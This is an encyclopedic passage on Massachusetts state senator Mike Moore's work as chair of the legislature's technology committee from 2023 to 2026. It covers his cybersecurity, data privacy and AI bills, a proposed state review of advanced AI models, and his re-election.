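The committee's subject was wider than the special committee had proposed. Besides cyber security, it covered broadband access, public telecommunications networks and fifth-generation wireless service, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity*. Security Magazine's *Massachusetts introduces committee to address cybersecurity* gives September 8, 2021, as the date of its first hearing.

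The evidence that the 2018 report led to the committee's creation comes mainly from Moore. Government Technology's account, based on its interview with him, moves directly from the special committee's recommendation to Spilka's decision to advance the new committee. Two of his colleagues from the inquiry also link it to the new committee. Lesser joined the committee, and Creem, who had suggested a permanent one in 2017, was Senate majority leader when it began.

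However, the article is paraphrasing Moore on this point, and he had a reason to credit his own report. The Bankers Association's summary of the leaders' announcement doesn't mention the 2018 inquiry. Neither does NECN's *Committee Plans 'Proactive' Approach to Protect Mass. From Cybercrime*, in which Finegold and Campbell attribute the first hearing to the spread of online crime and public worry about hospitals, water and the power grid.

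The timing also suggests other causes. The legislature created no such committee in 2019 or 2020, although the report was already on file and Spilka led the Senate throughout both years. A joint committee needs the House's agreement, and by February 2021 the House had a new Speaker and the pandemic had moved much of daily life online. The report probably helped make the idea familiar in the Senate, but there is too little evidence to say that the committee's creation depended on it.

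Moore's early work on the subject did not give him control over the new committee's agenda. In February 2022 the committee included his bill S.225, which concerned data, in a study order, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Order relative to authorizing the joint committee on Advanced Information Technology* (2022). A study order usually ends a bill's chances for the session.

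## Chair of the technology committee, 2023–2026

Spilka made Moore Senate chair of the technology committee in February 2023 as part of a large reshuffle. Young reports in *Rausch Retains Post in Spilka Senate Shakeup* that Spilka kept her top deputies but put different senators in charge of two-thirds of the joint committees. Moore seems to have directly succeeded Barry Finegold, who became the technology committee's first Senate chair in 2021. The House co-chair was Tricia Farley-Bouvier of Pittsfield, who had worked with Moore on the campus sexual assault law.

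A week earlier, three Democrats had voted to keep the Senate president's term limit. Young reported that John Keenan of Quincy was the only one of the three whose chairmanship changed in the reshuffle. Moore's chairmanship also changed, from Post Audit and Oversight to technology, so he must have either voted to lift the limit or not voted.

### Committee posts since 2023

Moore sat on seven committees in the 2023–2024 session, according to his *Senator Moore Announces Legislative Committee Assignments* (2023). He was vice chair of Financial Services for a third session and kept his seats on Ways and Means, Public Safety and Environment. He also joined the joint committees on bonding and revenue.

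He has eight committees in 2025–2026:

- Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity (chair)
- Financial Services (vice chair)
- Intergovernmental Affairs
- Bonding, Capital Expenditures and State Assets
- Environment and Natural Resources
- Public Safety and Homeland Security
- Higher Education
- Municipalities and Regional Government

This list comes from Senator Mike Moore's website, and the count matches his Massachusetts Legislature biography, which lists two leadership posts and six other seats. The biography on his own website lists only five other seats. That was correct for 2023–2024, so the text probably dates from then.

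Moore's new list of committees does not include Ways and Means, where he had been a member since 2011. It is unclear why he left. The seat would have been useful to him, because his technology committee's biggest bills have tended to stop in Ways and Means.

### What the committee covers and how bills reach it

Artificial intelligence became the committee's main business, although the Massachusetts Legislature's official description of the committee doesn't mention it. According to that description, the committee considers cyber security, broadband, telecommunications and "other such matters as may be referred." Moore told The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, that AI "was just starting to explode" when he became chair (*State Senator Michael Moore discusses state legislation on artificial intelligence*, 2025).

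Moore also told The Tech that he had recommended the original cyber security study to the Senate President, which reverses the order of events in Government Technology's account.

Members file their bills at the start of a session, more than 7,000 in 2023, and the clerk's office refers each one to a committee. The committee can merge several bills into a new draft, which gets a new number. After a favorable report, a bill with significant costs or consequences usually goes to Ways and Means before the full chamber votes.

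The clerk sends some technology bills to committees other than Moore's. In 2025, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's list of his bills, his bill on advanced robots went to Judiciary, his drone bill to Public Safety, and his bill against using algorithms to fix rents to Housing.

### The 2023 cybersecurity and AI bill

In December 2023 the committee unanimously approved a bill that combined Moore's proposed cybersecurity commission with several other members' proposals. It became S.2539, Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*. The summary from Senator Mike Moore describes these main provisions:

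- **Security code:** A new Cybersecurity Control Board would set minimum requirements for matters such as encryption, testing and incident response. It would have to consider an organization's size and resources.
- **Training:** All public employees, including those in local government, would take an online cybersecurity course.
- **Incident reports:** Operators of critical infrastructure would report cyber incidents to the Commonwealth Fusion Center, the state's hub for sharing information on threats. The reports would be exempt from the public records law.
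- **Data breaches:** The existing breach law would also cover biometric, genetic, health and location data, as well as passwords and email addresses.
- **Government systems:** A state fund would lend agencies money to modernize their technology, which they would repay within seven years.
- **Automated decisions:** A commission would study how government and business use automated decision systems, and recommend rules to the legislature.
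- **Robots:** The bill would ban robots and drones with mounted weapons, with exceptions for the US military and its contractors. Police would need a warrant to send a robot onto private property.

The bill would also have put the state's cyber incident response team, which existed only by executive order, into law.

Moore argued that banking, health and tax records sat on servers that might be open to attack, and called the bill a "paradigm shift in cybersecurity and AI policy." That description fits cybersecurity better than AI, because the bill would have created a security code and a board to run it, while its main AI measure was a study. Most of his office's examples also concerned cybersecurity, including a breach affecting 36 million Xfinity customers and attacks on water systems by a group linked to Iran. The only AI example was the drugstore chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition,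 which had falsely tagged shoppers as shoplifters.

The bill went to Senate Ways and Means, where Moore was then a member, and got no further before the session ended. He filed it again in 2025 as S.49, with James Eldridge as co-petitioner. The summary in *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (Moore, 2025) mentions "regulatory boards for cybersecurity and AI." If that wording is exact, the new version would give an AI board the power to make rules, whereas the 2023 bill proposed only a study.

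Moore told The Tech that he prefers boards to detailed statutes because a statute may go 10 or 20 years without an update, while an agency can issue emergency regulations quickly. He wanted industry members on the boards because companies in different sectors use different systems and need different standards. He said he had learned this from "every industry that came in" to the hearings eight years earlier. However, the special committee's report records only three witnesses, all state employees. He may have been thinking of later conversations with companies.

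Five senators on the committee voted for S.49, including the Republican Peter Durant. Michael Barrett reserved his rights, taking no position, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senators Votes*. The bill then went to Senate Ways and Means, where it remained in June 2026, according to the Legislature's *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2025).

### Technology bills in 2025–2026

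The table lists the committee's main bills this session and the last stage recorded for each.

| Bill | Purpose | Moore's role | Last recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.2619 | Give consumers rights over their personal data | Filed S.45, one of three bills behind the committee's draft | Passed both chambers in different versions; final text unsettled in December 2026 |
| S.49 | Cybersecurity training, standards and regulatory boards | Filed it with Eldridge | Reported favorably; in Senate Ways and Means, June 2026 |
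| S.35 | Limit electronic monitoring of workers | Committee chair; Dylan Fernandes filed it | Reported favorably, October 2025 |
| S.2630 | Create a state AI board and a fund for AI businesses | Committee chair; Finegold filed the original | Reported favorably, October 2025 |
| S.2631 | Ban malicious deception about elections | Filed the original, S.44 | Reported favorably, October 2025 |
| S.2632 | Limit AI in health insurance decisions and therapy | Filed the original, S.46, with Eldridge | Reported favorably, October 2025 |
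| S.2633 | Extend child sexual abuse material laws to AI images | Filed the original, S.48 | Reported favorably, October 2025 |

### Data privacy

The data privacy bill has come closest to becoming law. In May 2024, the committee reported an earlier data privacy bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing the Massachusetts Data Privacy Act* (2024). That bill was based on a proposal by Cynthia Creem and Jason Lewis and did not advance beyond Senate Ways and Means.

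Moore filed his own version in 2025. The committee scheduled a hearing on it for April 9, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing the Massachusetts Data Privacy Act* (2025). On May 12 the committee combined his bill with two others and reported the result favorably. Ways and Means wrote another draft in September, according to the Legislature's *An Act establishing the Massachusetts data privacy act* (2025), so the text the Senate passed 40 to 0 on September 25 was two drafts removed from Moore's. The bill would protect people's precise location, health information, and face and fingerprint scans from exploitation, according to a Senate summary reposted in Brownsberger's *The Massachusetts Data Privacy Act, S.2608* (2025).

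Moore told The Tech that companies were mainly concerned about consistency. He agreed that a single national system would be best, because "it's hard to have 50 states with 50 different regulatory systems." He replied that every part of his bill was already in force in another state, and said he had also looked at a bipartisan national proposal and at laws in California, Maryland and Connecticut. That is a reasonable reply to the charge that the rules are unworkable, but it only partly addresses the concern about consistency, because a bill that combines parts of several states' laws can still differ from, or be stricter than, the law in any one of them.

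The House passed its version 146 to 0 on June 4, 2026. Companies would need clear consent before selling or sharing sensitive data, and could not sell precise location data at all, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). The bill would apply to companies that handle data on at least 100,000 consumers. The attorney general could sue any company that broke the rules, but individuals could sue only the largest data holders. Farley-Bouvier said this would protect small businesses while giving the law "more teeth" against big technology companies.

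The Senate rejected the House's changes a week later. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing the Massachusetts data privacy act* (2025) lists the six legislators whom the chambers chose to negotiate a final text of the bill, the session's most advanced on technology. Farley-Bouvier is one of the three from the House. The three senators are Creem, Finegold and the Republican Patrick O'Connor, so Moore has no formal part in this last stage. Creem had filed the previous session's bill and Finegold had led the committee before Moore, so both knew the subject.

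In early December 2026, the ACLU of Massachusetts was still asking supporters to press for a final law in *Lawmakers should finish what they started*. The group wants residents to have the right to sue and says technology companies are lobbying to weaken the legislation.

### The five AI bills of October 2025

On September 11, 2025, the committee heard 14 bills on AI and related subjects in under two and a half hours. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Hearing Details* (2025) lists three from Moore and two from Farley-Bouvier. Other members' bills dealt with social media algorithms, digital copies of performers and data centers' electricity use.

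The committee's senators approved five of the Senate bills the next month without a dissenting vote. House members did not take part, apparently because of joint rules the Legislature adopted in June 2025. Separate votes make a Senate chair less dependent on the House at the committee stage, though a bill still needs House approval to become law.

Moore's office set out the details in Senator Mike Moore's *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025):

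- **Workplace monitoring (S.35):** Employers could monitor workers electronically only while they were on duty, and only with their written consent. They could not rely mainly on the resulting data to hire, promote or discipline people. If they used it in such a decision, they would have to tell the worker at least 30 days before the decision took effect.
- **State AI board (S.2630):** A permanent board called MassCompute would work with the attorney general on AI regulations. A new trust fund would support the state's AI Hub and programs for AI entrepreneurs.
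- **Elections (S.2631):** In the 90 days before an election, it would be illegal to mislead voters maliciously about voting times, places and rules, or about endorsements. The ban would apply whether or not the material came from AI, with exceptions for satire and for news reports that flag the material as doubtful.
- **Health care (S.2632):** Insurers could use AI to help with decisions about treatment, but a health care provider would have to make them. Only licensed professionals could provide therapy, although they could use AI for support with the patient's written consent.
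- **Child sexual abuse material (S.2633):** Existing laws would cover computer-generated images that a reasonable person would take for a real child.

According to Agency Checklists' *Slate of AI Regulation Bills Released to Senate* (2025), Moore said there were "very few legal limitations" on AI in Massachusetts and that this left everyone uncertain. He presented the bills as a balance between protecting residents and keeping the state's economy innovative. Several of the bills follow laws elsewhere, including the health care bill, which borrows from California on insurance and from Illinois on therapy.

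The election bill addresses a subject that Finegold had brought to the committee in the previous session. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Hearing Details* lists Finegold's S.2730, on "deceptive and fraudulent deepfakes in election communications," and Moore's 2025 petition uses the same phrase. The House passed its own legislation on AI in campaign advertisements in 2026.

### State rules and federal limits

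Moore has also opposed federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 he and other legislators opposed a proposed congressional moratorium, which they said would leave states "powerless to act" (Senator Mike Moore, *Massachusetts Legislators Announce Opposition to Federal AI Regulation Moratorium*).

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Five senators and eight representatives from the technology committee wrote to the governor, the state attorney general and the state's members of Congress, urging them to fight the order (Senator Mike Moore, *Massachusetts Legislators Announce Opposition to AI Regulation Moratorium Order*, 2025). This position is consistent with Moore's remarks to The Tech. He wanted national rules, and the order would challenge state rules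 without replacing them with national ones.

The Senate's most ambitious AI proposal was part of an economic development bill it passed in July 2026. The bill would require leading developers to have their most advanced models independently reviewed at least every 120 days, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). Reviewers would judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe that killed or seriously injured at least 50 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The state would publish the findings but could not use them to stop a company's work.

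OpenAI objected that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could help prevent such disasters. It preferred a uniform standard based on Illinois's yearly audits. Anthropic, a rival developer, called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." In August, the House and Governor Maura Healey had not yet agreed to the proposal.

Moore's role in this proposal is unclear. The title of S.2630, which his committee had approved the previous fall, also combines economic development with AI safety, so the Senate may have drawn on that bill. But his office's summary of S.2630 doesn't mention reviews of AI models.

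On November 17, 2026, Moore hosted a discussion at the State House on AI and jobs with Shauna Conway, founder of Strategic Growth and Innovation. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's *AI and Labor Roundtable*, the discussion covered how government could protect workers without restricting innovation.

### The governor's AI task force

In early 2024 Moore joined the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Task Force, which Governor Healey had created to study AI's effects and advise her and the legislature. Its members came from industry, universities and government, and they split into groups on areas such as medicine and climate technology. Moore, already vice chair of the legislature's Financial Services committee, worked in the financial technology group.

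By his account, much of the work was about helping the industry grow. Members discussed tax incentives, investment in the electrical grid, and how to make places such as Cambridge and Worcester stronger centers for technology. They agreed that schools needed to teach more technology but lacked the teachers.

Moore told The Tech that $100 million in potential funding was available through the task force. A few days after the interview, Healey announced a $31 million investment in the state's AI Hub. This work differed from his role on the committee, where most of the AI bills were about limits. S.2630 would both regulate AI and help pay for the hub.

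### Laws in 2023 and 2024

Moore's official biography also credits him with parts of three recent laws but does not link any of them to the technology committee. He introduced a provision in the fiscal year 2024 state budget that lets pharmacists prescribe hormonal birth control to qualifying patients, who no longer need to see a doctor first.

Moore "championed" a provision in a 2024 law on sharing intimate images without consent. The provision defines coercive control, in which an abuser uses threats to make a victim comply, and extends protections to cover it that had covered only physical or emotional abuse. It is unclear whether Moore wrote the provision.

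His part in the other 2024 law is even less clear, because the biography says only that he "stewarded" it. The law deals with PFAS, a group of long-lasting toxic chemicals, in firefighters' protective gear. Manufacturers had to start disclosing the chemicals by 2025, and a complete ban takes effect by 2027. In 2025, Moore also filed a bill for a PFAS research and development fund for public safety.

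### The present district and the elections of 2022–2026

Since 2022 Moore has run in a district that the legislature redrew after the 2020 census. Unlike the district that first elected him in 2008, it includes Westborough but not Leicester or Upton. Leicester and Upton cast about 13% of the votes for the three Senate candidates in 2008. The district still includes Shrewsbury, the only community he lost in that election.

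Moore won re-election in 2022 and 2024. He won the Democratic primary on September 1, 2026, and no one qualified for the Republican primary in his district, according to Hense (2026), in *Attorney Persis Yu Ousts Democratic Incumbent in Norfolk and Suffolk Senate District*. Hense gives vote counts for the contested primaries but not for Moore's, so Moore probably had no Democratic challenger either. He won a tenth two-year term in the November 3 general election, for which the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2026) lists no opponent.
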